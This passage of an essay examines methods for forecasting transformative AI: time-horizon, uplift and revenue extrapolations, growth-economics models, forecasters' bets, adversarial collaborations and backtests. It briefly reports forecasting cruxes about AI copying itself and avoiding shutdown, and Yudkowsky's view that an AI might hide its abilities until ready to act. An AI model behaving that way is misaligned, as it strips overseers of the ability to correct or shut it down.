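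The forecasters first relied on METR's time horizons to estimate when the automated coder would arrive. They had to decide how long the horizon takes to double, what horizon an automated coder needs, and whether later doublings come faster. The table shows how each choice affects the result in a simplified version with no feedback from AI research. This version starts from a one-hour horizon and counts 2,000 working hours in a year.

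| Horizon needed | Time per doubling | Months until automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 5.5 months | 69 |
| 1 year | 5.5 months | 60 |
| 3 years | 4 months | 50 |
| 1 year | 4 months | 44 |
| 1 year | 4 months at first, then 10% less each time | 27 |
| 1 year | 4 months at first, then 10% more each time | 74 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) made changes of this kind in April. METR had revised its test, and new models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had kept up the fast trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo shortened the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon needed at an 80% success rate from three years to one, because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive. His median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

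The first two inputs have some support in data, but nobody has measured what horizon an automated coder needs. Whether later doublings speed up matters even more. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing that setting can move the model's date from 2028 to 2049. Ord adds that an AI's horizon could become infinite without the AI being as intelligent as a person. It would reliably complete every kind of task in the test but might still be unable to do other things, such as learn efficiently from a few examples.

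In August, the forecasters added two alternatives to time horizons. The first is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Lifland and colleagues assume that the extra speed, uplift minus 1, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2 in August 2026, estimated that the extra speed doubles every five months, and thought an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, the extra speed must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so an automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

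Forecasts based on coding uplift depend less on the shape of the curve than those based on time horizons, because fewer doublings remain. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, the wait would shrink from 21 months to 18, and if each took 10% more, it would grow to 25. For time horizons, the same changes gave 27 and 74 months. But present uplift is hard to measure. METR's study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considers too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees, who may be biased the other way, reported an uplift of 4. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 delays Kokotajlo's date by about a year, to May 2029.

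The second alternative is revenue. Before adding it to the model, the forecasters tried a simple extrapolation. The leading AI companies earned about $20 billion a year in late 2025, and revenue was growing by a factor of 4.1 annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The forecasters acknowledged that growth in every earlier technology industry had slowed well before that point, and that no particular revenue marks the arrival of human-level AI.

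All three methods gave similar dates for the automated coder, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. This is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasts, because the same forecasters chose the inputs, the same few AI models drove all three trends, and the methods share the rest of the calculation. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's August medians were both about half a year earlier than their April ones. The forecasters also began simulating the time needed to train each new AI, which made very fast takeoffs less likely, as Ord's argument implies.

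Changes to the model's structure have sometimes shifted its forecasts more than new data has. When the forecasters rebuilt it in December 2025, their median date for full coding automation moved three to five years later, mainly because they changed how they modelled AI speeding up research before it can do all of it. The forecasters also adjust the model's results using their own judgement. With Lifland's inputs, the model gave a 43% chance that superintelligence would follow the automated coder within three years. Lifland raised this to 60%, largely because the model leaves out the automation of chip production and the wider economy.

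METR's simpler model has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and its assumptions are deliberately cautious. AI never does all of the research, and software efficiency cannot grow faster than exponentially unless research inputs do. If AI does a fraction f of the work almost instantly, the work gets done 1 ÷ (1 − f) times as fast. In the median simulation, AI's share of the work passes 99% in 2032. In most simulations, research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. A forecaster can therefore expect transformative AI in the 2030s without believing in an intelligence explosion, as long as people keep adding chips.

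### Which part of the dispute is now about parameters

These models take most of their mathematics from growth economics. The ratio r is the λ/φ of the ideas equation, applied to AI software instead of the economy's technology. METR's formula for automation is the strictest form of the economists' formula for bottlenecks. The AI Futures Model resembles an earlier model by Davidson and Epoch AI's GATE, both of which use the same account of research.

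An economist and an intelligence-centred forecaster can therefore compare numerical estimates, which Hanson and Yudkowsky could not do in 2008. The economist might think that software research has the same returns as research in the whole economy, where r (λ/φ) is about a third. In the software model, each doubling would then take four times as long as the last, and the loop would quickly die out. The forecaster might think r is 1.2. AI companies could help to measure r by publishing their research spending and software efficiency. The economist and the forecaster can also compare estimates of the share of research that depends on experiments.

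Intelligence-centred models cannot yet represent intelligence directly. Cunningham and colleagues treat a more capable AI as equivalent to a larger number of less capable ones. Based on estimates from 2023, one extra point on the capabilities index is worth 16 to 35% more AI researchers. For the loop of AI improving AI research to sustain itself at r = 1, running AI researchers would have to account for at least half of a company's research spending, a share that companies do not publish. Yudkowsky rejects the equivalence. He faulted Hanson's economic models for leaving out any mind smarter than a person, and pointed out that an intelligent agent, unlike uranium restrained by a control rod, looks for ways around obstacles. A sufficiently intelligent AI might find kinds of research that need few experiments and that no number of weaker researchers would have found.

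Ord accepts that models of efficiency describe an explosion of labour, not of intelligence. He suggests treating them as a lower bound, since AI could also use its effort to become more intelligent. But he doubts that unlimited computing power would make today's kind of AI good at tasks whose results are hard to check, so the bound may not hold for general ability.

The remaining disagreement is about which past cases are relevant. Economists measure returns in industries where people did the research, while Yudkowsky looks to the evolution of the brain. If he is right, the returns could change sharply once AI surpasses the best human researchers, and a value of r measured before then would be a poor guide to later returns.

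## Getting rival camps to name predictions on which they differ

Economists, ecologists and intelligence-centred forecasters can all explain most AI developments after they happen. To judge which framework deserves more trust, a reader needs events to which the three camps gave different probabilities beforehand.

### How to choose a question

The camps need to choose an event that both their models bear on. For example, Hendrycks expects many AI systems to stay close in ability, whereas Yudkowsky expects one to pull far ahead. That is too loose to score, so the camps would have to agree on a more exact question, such as whether, before the end of 2028, some developer's best system will go unmatched on the Epoch Capabilities Index for twelve months. Each camp then writes down a probability, preferably without seeing the other's.

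Suppose that a reader trusts two camps equally, and that camp A gives the event a probability of p and camp B gives it q. By Bayes' rule, the reader's trust in A should become

p ÷ (p + q) if the event happens

(1 − p) ÷ (2 − p − q) if it does not

The ratio of p to q determines how much the reader learns if the event happens. But an event with a large ratio may be very unlikely. The reader's trust changes by half the difference between p and q, averaged over both outcomes, so the best questions have a large difference as well as a large ratio.

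For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues collected forecasts in 2023 from people concerned that AI will cause a catastrophe and from people sceptical of the danger. The table ranks six of their questions, using each group's median forecast. All but the second resolve by 2030.

| Event | Concerned | Sceptics | Trust in the concerned group if it happens | If it does not | Average change |
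|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government requires tests of AI models before release | 80% | 10% | 89% | 18% | 35 points |
| Economic growth exceeds 15% in some year before 2070 | 43% | 2% | 96% | 37% | 20.5 |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 96% | 43% | 12 |
| American growth averages over 4% from 2023 to 2030 | 25% | 10% | 71% | 45% | 7.5 |
| AI causes two deadly disasters, the second larger | 9% | 0.2% | 98% | 48% | 4.4 |
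| AI risk becomes more politicised | 20% | 20% | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The two disasters have by far the largest ratio, 45 to 1, but rank fifth. Neither group expects them to happen, so the reader will probably learn almost nothing from them.

The top-ranked question would show which group is better at forecasting regulation, but the answer would not change either group's median estimate of the danger. The question about 15% growth bears directly on transformative AI, but a "no" cannot be confirmed until 2070. The question about AI copying itself is therefore the best of the six for a reader who wants to know soon how dangerous AI is.

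### Yudkowsky and Christiano's search for a bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano spent a September evening looking for predictions on which they differed, in a chat they later published (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had argued in a 2018 essay that AI would transform the economy gradually enough for people to see it coming.

Christiano proposed testing whether world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of 19% a year. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* puts the current doubling time at about 25 years. Christiano reasoned that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that is still valuable enough to speed up the whole economy. He gave a sudden takeoff about one chance in three, which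 suggests he gave the four-year doubling about two in three. Yudkowsky was confident that the four-year doubling would not come first.

The two disagreed strongly about a measurable event, but Yudkowsky did not accept world output as a test of his view. He mainly expected growth to stay around 5% a year until AI suddenly killed everyone. He thought regulation would keep AI from raising output much, just as bureaucracy delayed vaccines that scientists could already design in a day. He also compared AI to a nuclear reactor, which behaves very differently at k = 0.999 and k = 1.001, so AI just short of the threshold might do little for the economy. An AI might also hide its abilities until it was ready to act.

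On these assumptions, nobody would live to see the test favour Yudkowsky, though they could see it count against him. Years of ordinary growth don't support his view over Christiano's, because Christiano also expects ordinary growth until AI becomes powerful.

They looked for a question that would resolve earlier, and Christiano suggested the revenue from Codex, an OpenAI model that wrote computer code. He expected it to start below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised by five years of stagnation or by a massive leap within two years, so he had no competing growth forecast to offer. They could have scored even such a broad forecast if both had given probabilities. If Christiano had given 60% to revenue growing by a factor of 1.5 to 3 a year, and Yudkowsky 20%, growth in that range would have favoured Christiano three to one.

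Later, in the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, his post about the wager he and Yudkowsky eventually made, Christiano offered a bet on economic growth. He gave a 25% chance that automation would cause four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045. Four years of 10% growth would raise output by 46%, well short of a doubling. Christiano admitted that the bet was unsatisfying, because Yudkowsky could hardly win it before 2045 unless the world was about to end.

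### The wager on the Mathematical Olympiad

Yudkowsky and Christiano settled on a disagreement about the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest in which school students attempt six problems. In November 2021, Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI would be capable of a gold medal by the end of 2025. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at any of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem. When Christiano restated the odds in February 2022, he treated Yudkowsky's as exactly 16%.

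In July 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six International Math Olympiad problems, just enough for gold (Epoch AI, *We didn't learn much from the IMO*, 2025). Neither solved the sixth and hardest problem. According to the announcement quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (2025), OpenAI gave its model the same two 4.5-hour sessions that students get, with no tools or internet access. Christiano confirmed that the prediction about gold had come true.

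Yudkowsky had given this event twice the probability that Christiano had. A reader who trusted them equally before and judged them by this forecast alone should now give Yudkowsky 67% of that trust. If no AI had won gold, Christiano's share would have risen only to 52%, because he had given that outcome a probability of 0.92 and Yudkowsky had given it 0.84. Christiano described the stakes as one bit of credit for Yudkowsky if an AI won gold and an eighth of a bit for himself if none did. The expected change in trust was only 4 percentage points, less than for five of the six questions in the table.

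Two to one still gives Yudkowsky's framework too much credit. Christiano called the bet mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in, and doubted that either man's view was particularly careful. He also noted that they were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems. Companies had invested little in the field, so a leap there would not show that leaps occur where investment is heavy. One commenter proposed multiplying Yudkowsky's weight by 1.05 instead of 2, which seems about right for the frameworks and would move an undecided reader from 50% to 51%.

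The way they chose the question also favoured Yudkowsky. Christiano recalled in a comment on Manifold's prediction market about the wager, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, that he first thought gold by 2025 was completely out of reach. He raised his estimate that same week after looking at real problems. He thought he had overestimated the difficulty of tasks in his own field, and that Yudkowsky had picked the topic on which they disagreed most. But he also said that AI's progress in mathematics since then had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

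The medal could matter more for forecasts of AI than for the contest between the two men. Christiano had said in advance that it might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. Epoch AI thinks the medal revealed little new ability, because the five solved problems were no harder than some that AI had already solved, and the unsolved sixth was exceptionally hard. If so, anyone following AI's earlier results should have raised their probabilities most of the way before July 2025.

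### Eight weeks of adversarial collaboration

Yudkowsky and Christiano had no moderator and little time. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues, working with the Forecasting Research Institute, ran an eight-week adversarial collaboration with 22 people. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds. The project followed a 2022 tournament in which experts and superforecasters disagreed about AI and barely persuaded each other.

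The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1%. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists whom Rosenberg and colleagues expected to put the chance of a catastrophe above 10%. The researchers began looking for them with suggestions from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

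Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The two summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes, preferably ones that would resolve by 2030. Participants and researchers produced about 250 ideas. The researchers turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts. They also wrote four questions that were more rigorous and took about an hour each to answer. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

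For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the calculation with an imaginary forecaster, Alice, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, in which case she would raise her estimate to 28%. If it does not, her estimate must fall to 15.7%, because the two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, have to average 20%. The average size of such changes is the question's "value of information". Rosenberg and colleagues measured it on a logarithmic scale, so that a change from 0.1% to 0.2% could count for more than one from 15% to 18%.

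Participants' views hardly changed. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, though their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%. The concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Six of them lowered their forecasts, but three did so because governments and the public had begun to respond to AI after the release of GPT-4.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between the median pair, one sceptic and one concerned participant, by roughly 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. If evaluators do find these abilities, the median sceptic's estimate rises tenfold, to 1%, while the median concerned participant's is still 25%.

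The result is partly due to the arithmetic of small probabilities. People who put the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%, because their possible later estimates must average 0.1%. The 5% is also for a single question. Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask what participants would believe if several events happened together, so the cruxes may explain more in combination.

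The two groups would also learn most from different evidence. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the most informative for the median concerned participant was whether respected alignment researchers would change their minds, and for the median sceptic, whether superforecasters would. Such cruxes help an outsider little, because they don't specify what would change those people's minds. Faster American economic growth by 2030, which many commentators treat as an important sign, had no value of information for the median member of either group.

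Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that misunderstanding was not the main cause of the disagreement, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Both groups thought AI would probably surpass humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. They disagreed about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. Their estimates of the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

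Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of this gap to different starting points. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group began from cases in which species died out after a more intelligent one arrived, as large mammals did on most continents after humans reached them. This reliance on different past cases is the sign of a disagreement about frameworks.

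The study included only 22 people, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how most forecasters would behave. Its main question was about catastrophe, and a weak crux for that question could be a strong one for the arrival of transformative AI. The study later appeared as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* in the December 2025 issue of *Risk Analysis*.

Other adversarial collaborations have changed minds somewhat more often. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in them. About 34% reported that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave more complicated answers.

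### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now asks such questions on a larger scale. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which produced the median date of 2050 for human-level AI, began in the summer of 2025. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year project that surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and members of the public each month. Repeating questions shows how the same people change their views, and short-range questions show who forecasts well.

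Experts disagree among themselves more than they disagree with superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in experts' forecasts to differences between people and half to each person's own uncertainty. Experts and superforecasters give similar answers to most questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. But people who give similar numbers often have different reasons. Some saw high company valuations and rapid data centre construction as a bubble, while others expected AI agents to bring in far more revenue.

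The panel's experts disagree widely on some questions, such as whether AI will solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. These are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the top quarter of experts gave this an 81% chance and the bottom quarter gave it 30%. A reader who starts out trusting both quarters equally should give the more optimistic one 73% of that trust if the event happens by 2040 and 21% if it does not. However, the experts in each quarter are not a camp with a shared framework, and the top quarter may consist of different people on the next question. The answer is therefore most useful alongside the same people's predictions on other topics.

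In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported the first repeat of an earlier question about AI's effect on society by 2040. Panellists answered on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. The table shows the average level expected by people who answered both times.

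| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

Level 9 is close to the definition of transformative AI. In spring 2026 the experts gave levels 9 and 10 a combined chance of 35% by 2040, and the superforecasters gave them 31.5%. The averages rose only slightly because many changes cancelled out. About 15% of respondents moved up by more than one level, and 11% moved down by more than one level.

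Superforecasters revised their forecasts about twice as much as experts did, and they now expect two milestones sooner than experts do. Their median date for human-level AI is 2047, compared with the experts' 2050. For AI that completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success, their median is 2028, compared with 2030. The panel had not asked for these dates before, so its results don't show how much earlier the forecasts have become.

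AI has progressed faster than the panel forecast over the short range. When the spring survey opened, the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. In a survey in late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on a hard programming test would reach 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after that survey closed. One reader pointed out that this meant solving 5 of 15 problems, so a couple of extra solutions made much of the difference.

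### Why good questions are scarce

Even careful people can write a question that measures the wrong thing. LEAP asked what share of its panellists would say at the end of 2030 that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. It then reported the answers as the probabilities of those scenarios. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's ...* (2025), objected that these are different quantities. Someone who is sure that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" thinks there is almost no chance that most of the panel will choose it. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report.

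The Olympiad wager was also ambiguous about its deadline. Yudkowsky had spoken of AI being capable by the end of 2025, while Christiano had meant an AI built before that year's contest in July. Christiano said he would have given 10% instead of 8% if companies could attempt the 2025 problems until the end of the year. The July result satisfied both versions, but if the first success had come in November, the two would have disagreed about who had won. Before the contest, Christiano wrote out rules for time limits, partial credit and repeated attempts, so that a company could not run a system a hundred times and report only the best result.

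The most informative questions may also resolve too late to be useful. For the median concerned participant in the adversarial collaboration, learning whether growth exceeds 15% in some year before 2070 would be worth about 9% as much as knowing whether AI causes a catastrophe. The best question that resolves by 2030 would be worth only 2.4% as much. If one group forecasts 2030 well, readers would still have to judge how much more to trust its forecasts for 2100, which the Forecasting Research Institute leaves open.

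Rival camps sometimes make similar near-term predictions. The median forecasts for METR's time horizon at the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3.0 among the public. A result far above all three would be a reason to expect faster progress, but little reason to trust one group over another. Christiano told Yudkowsky that he could accept a disagreement with no early test, as long as Yudkowsky did not claim credit for his own worldview's predictions.

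## Testing frameworks against past data

Rival camps that cannot agree on a question about the near future can still test their frameworks on existing data. But a model may match that data only because its builder adjusted it to fit. A backtest is a more demanding test, in which the forecaster fits the model to data up to some past date, then scores its predictions of what came after.

A retrodiction, which derives something that has already happened, is weak evidence for a framework if the forecaster already knew the answer. Suppose a framework is equally compatible with four outcomes, so that before the event its supporters should have given each one 25%. Afterwards, it is easy to write an account in which the framework implies what happened, as if it had given that outcome 100%. Compared with a rival that gave the outcome 25% in advance, the evidence then seems to favor the framework by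 four to one, although the two likelihoods were equal.

Hanson has warned that people cannot tell, in their own work, a real prediction from an explanation fitted to a known outcome. A forecaster who knows the outcome easily finds the argument that leads to it, and has no reason to look for equally natural arguments that lead to other outcomes.

Retrodictions should be discounted but still used, because there is little else to test on when events are rare, and only two past transitions are comparable to transformative AI. Retrodictions deserve more credit when researchers built the theory for another purpose. For example, economists developed semi-endogenous growth models largely to explain steady modern growth, but the same equations give accelerating growth for the centuries when higher output still led to larger populations. Retrodictions deserve less credit when a theory has many adjustable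 parts, or when its author chose which past events to count.

### Cross-validation step by step

Cross-validation produces several backtests from one data series. In the expanding-window version, the forecaster starts with the earliest data, predicts the next result, adds the actual result to the data and repeats. Suppose an AI test, run every six months, gives scores of 10, 13, 14, 18, 20 and 22. The forecaster compares a straight line with a parabola, which has an extra parameter that lets it bend.

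| Scores used for fitting | Next score | Line predicts | Parabola predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 3 | 18 | 16.3 | 13.0 |
| First 4 | 20 | 20.0 | 21.3 |
| First 5 | 22 | 22.5 | 23.0 |

The parabola passes exactly through the first three scores but misses the fourth by 5. The line fits those three less well but misses the fourth by only 1.7. Over all three rounds, the root mean square error (the square root of the average squared miss) is 1.0 for the line and 3.0 for the parabola. If both are fitted to all six scores at once, the parabola fits very slightly better, because a curve with an extra parameter can always fit at least as well.

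Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), a study from April, applies this method to four measures of AI capability:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon at a 50% success rate
- an index that combines several mathematics tests
- an index based on WeirdML V2, a test that gives AI five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools

The slowest-growing of the eight candidate curves was a straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola. One candidate had two separate lines, one for reasoning models (AI trained to work through a problem step by step before answering) and one for all other models. The other five were a line with at most one bend, a line whose slope rises slowly, a quadratic, a power law and an exponential. The researchers compared them as follows:

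1. Choose a first cutoff that leaves at least four or five results for fitting. For time horizons this was January 2024, and for the capabilities index June 2024.
2. Fit all eight curves to the results up to the cutoff.
3. Extend each curve and calculate its root mean square error on the results from the next six months.
4. Add one more result to the fitting data and repeat until the data run out.
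5. Average each curve's errors and rank the curves.
6. Remove single results, or short blocks of results, to see whether the ranking changes. Any curve that overtakes the winner in at least 5% of these trials counts as one of the best.

The two separate lines predicted best on three of the four measures. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. A single straight line predicted best on the fourth measure, WeirdML. Epoch AI suggests that companies had not trained their models for WeirdML's restricted conditions, but notes that the test had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a change.

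This is good evidence that AI progress sped up in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers. This was not obvious from the same kind of data a few months earlier. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method behind the capabilities index and described the trend as linear.

The result does not show which framework is right, because several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the two lines. The two lines imply that progress will continue at a new, faster but constant rate, whereas a hyperbola implies that it will head towards infinity. Six months is too short to tell such curves apart, because they differ mainly after several years.

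Each framework can also explain the acceleration. Growth economists can attribute it to investment in a productive new training method. Evolutionary theorists can argue that developers selected for what their tests reward, which would fit the lack of acceleration on WeirdML. Intelligence-centred forecasters can point to AI helping to improve AI. However, that feedback loop should make progress keep speeding up, and the best-fitting curve changes pace only once.

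Even this careful test involves some hindsight. The researchers hid later results when they fitted each curve, but they chose the eight curves in 2026, knowing that reasoning models had mattered. In January 2024 nobody could have proposed separate lines for reasoning models, because the first one came out that September. The latest time horizons were also hard to measure. METR (2026) noted in January that even its expanded test had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do.

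### The forecast of a plateau

Ge and colleagues, whose S-shaped curve for METR's time horizons suggested in February 2026 that progress may soon level off, measured every curve's error on the data used to fit it. Their own results show how little that can settle:

| Curve | Mean squared error on known data |
|---|---|
| Simple S-curve | 27 |
| Two S-curves, for basic ability and reasoning | 204 |
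| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Two flexible curves | 512 |
| Two exponentials | 2,875 |

Ge and colleagues argue mainly for the pair of S-curves. In that model, the horizon is the product of basic ability, which grew fastest in November 2024, and a boost from reasoning, which was due to grow fastest in June 2026. Choosing by lowest error alone would favor the simple S-curve, which has no such explanation. Much of the difference in error arises because they fitted the simple curve directly to the horizons, and the paired curves to AI's success or failure on individual tasks.

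An S-curve's ceiling is also hard to estimate before growth has clearly slowed. The early part of an S-curve is nearly exponential and the middle is nearly straight, so curves with very different ceilings can fit the same fifteen data points. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they had too little data to hold any back for testing and ask others to check the competing curves as new results arrive.

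The simple curve soon failed. This kind of S-curve is steepest exactly halfway to its ceiling, and Ge and colleagues put that point in June 2025, so the horizon should never have exceeded twice its level that month. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports METR's estimates of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. The 12-hour estimate is above the curve's ceiling, since it is more than double the five-hour estimate and the June 2025 level was lower still. It is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but later results support the same conclusion.

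Testing the paired S-curves took longer, because they stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results in November. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that leading models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would have grown about 2.4-fold between early July and the November update, while the paired curves should have been levelling off.

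METR's old exponential also turned out too low. Cotra calculated in January that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra's own median was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. METR changed its set of tasks during the year, so these comparisons are rough. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* was more cautious. Early in 2026, it forecast that the doubling time would lengthen from about 3.5 months to seven, beginning in 2026 and finishing in 2027, as companies ran out of cheap ways to expand reinforcement learning. The November figure shows no sign of this yet, but the forecast covers another year.

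ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, re-analysed the trend to include uncertainty in how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single horizon.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that AI has almost as much trouble with two-minute tasks as with 30-minute ones. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in time horizons was less impressive than it looked, but this cannot explain the recent growth, which took place well above 30 minutes.

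Progress may still plateau on work whose quality is hard to check. In METR's November update, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But time horizons did not measure such work when Ge and colleagues made their forecast, so a plateau there would not make their curves correct.

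### Roodman's model of world output

Time horizons cover only a few years and no transformation of the whole economy. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, used estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Without its random shocks, the model is roughly

growth rate of Y = s × Y^B + δ

where Y is world output, s and δ are constants, and B measures how strongly the size of the economy affects its growth. The shocks stand for events such as plagues and wars, so the model produces a range of possible histories instead of one curve. Roodman estimated B at 0.55. Each doubling of output therefore multiplies the growth rate by about 2^0.55, or 1.46, if δ is small enough to ignore. Starting from 2019, half of the simulated futures reach infinity by 2047. Roodman takes this as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could grow enormously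 or collapse, since real output cannot become infinite.

The model that Roodman tests in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) fits its own data well, with actual output mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. It did worse in a backtest. Roodman fitted the model to data through 1700, simulated many paths from there to 1820, and found that actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile. He then repeated the test for other dates, using only the data available before each.

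If the model were right, the 14 percentiles would be spread evenly from 0 to 100. But those for 1820, 1870 and 1913 were all above 90, which would have a one in a thousand chance of happening for any three dates picked in advance. The four since 1990 were all low. The model therefore predicted too little growth during the industrial revolution and too much in recent decades.

The recent error matters more for forecasts of transformative AI. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, so the model implied that growth would become nearly 50% faster, but it sped up by less. When Roodman used data only up to 2000, the median date for infinite output was 2031, 31 years away. With data up to 2019, it was 2047, still 28 years away.

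In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues used an equation similar to Roodman's to forecast that the human population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. The forecast, which Thorstad cites, has failed. The population growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

The results of Roodman's model depend far more on the choice of what to measure than on mistakes in the ancient data. Raising or lowering the estimates by their margins of error, which are largest for the earliest dates, moves the median date only to 2043 or 2050. The median date was 2175 when Roodman fitted the model to population, and when he fitted it to income per person, the median simulated history reached infinity by 6600 BCE.

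These failures are a reason to distrust the date of 2047, but they do not refute growth economics. Its usual explanation for the slowdown is the fall in birth rates, which a one-variable model cannot represent. However, economists gave this explanation after birth rates had fallen, so it is a retrodiction too. A commenter in the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* adds that slow periods tend to persist, which Roodman's model also leaves out, and guesses that allowing for this would delay the explosion by at least 20 to 40 years.

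### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus works out what should happen before growth explodes, then looks for it in American data. In his model, computers and software can replace labour. If the elasticity of substitution between them and labour is above 1, capital's share of income rises towards 100% and growth accelerates without limit. With an elasticity of 1.25, a fixed workforce and capital that improves by 10% a year, growth explodes after about 70 years.

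In 2026, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updated three of Nordhaus's six tests and dropped the others:

| Sign of an approaching explosion | Nordhaus's result | Stanford's assessment, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Ambiguous | Dropped: hard to estimate consistently |
| Productivity growth speeds up | No | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes | Strong evidence |
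| Capital rises ever faster relative to output | No | Dropped: could go either way |
| Computers and software make up more of all capital | Yes | Mild or strong, depending on the measure |
| Official figures miss large productivity gains | No | Dropped: no regular data |

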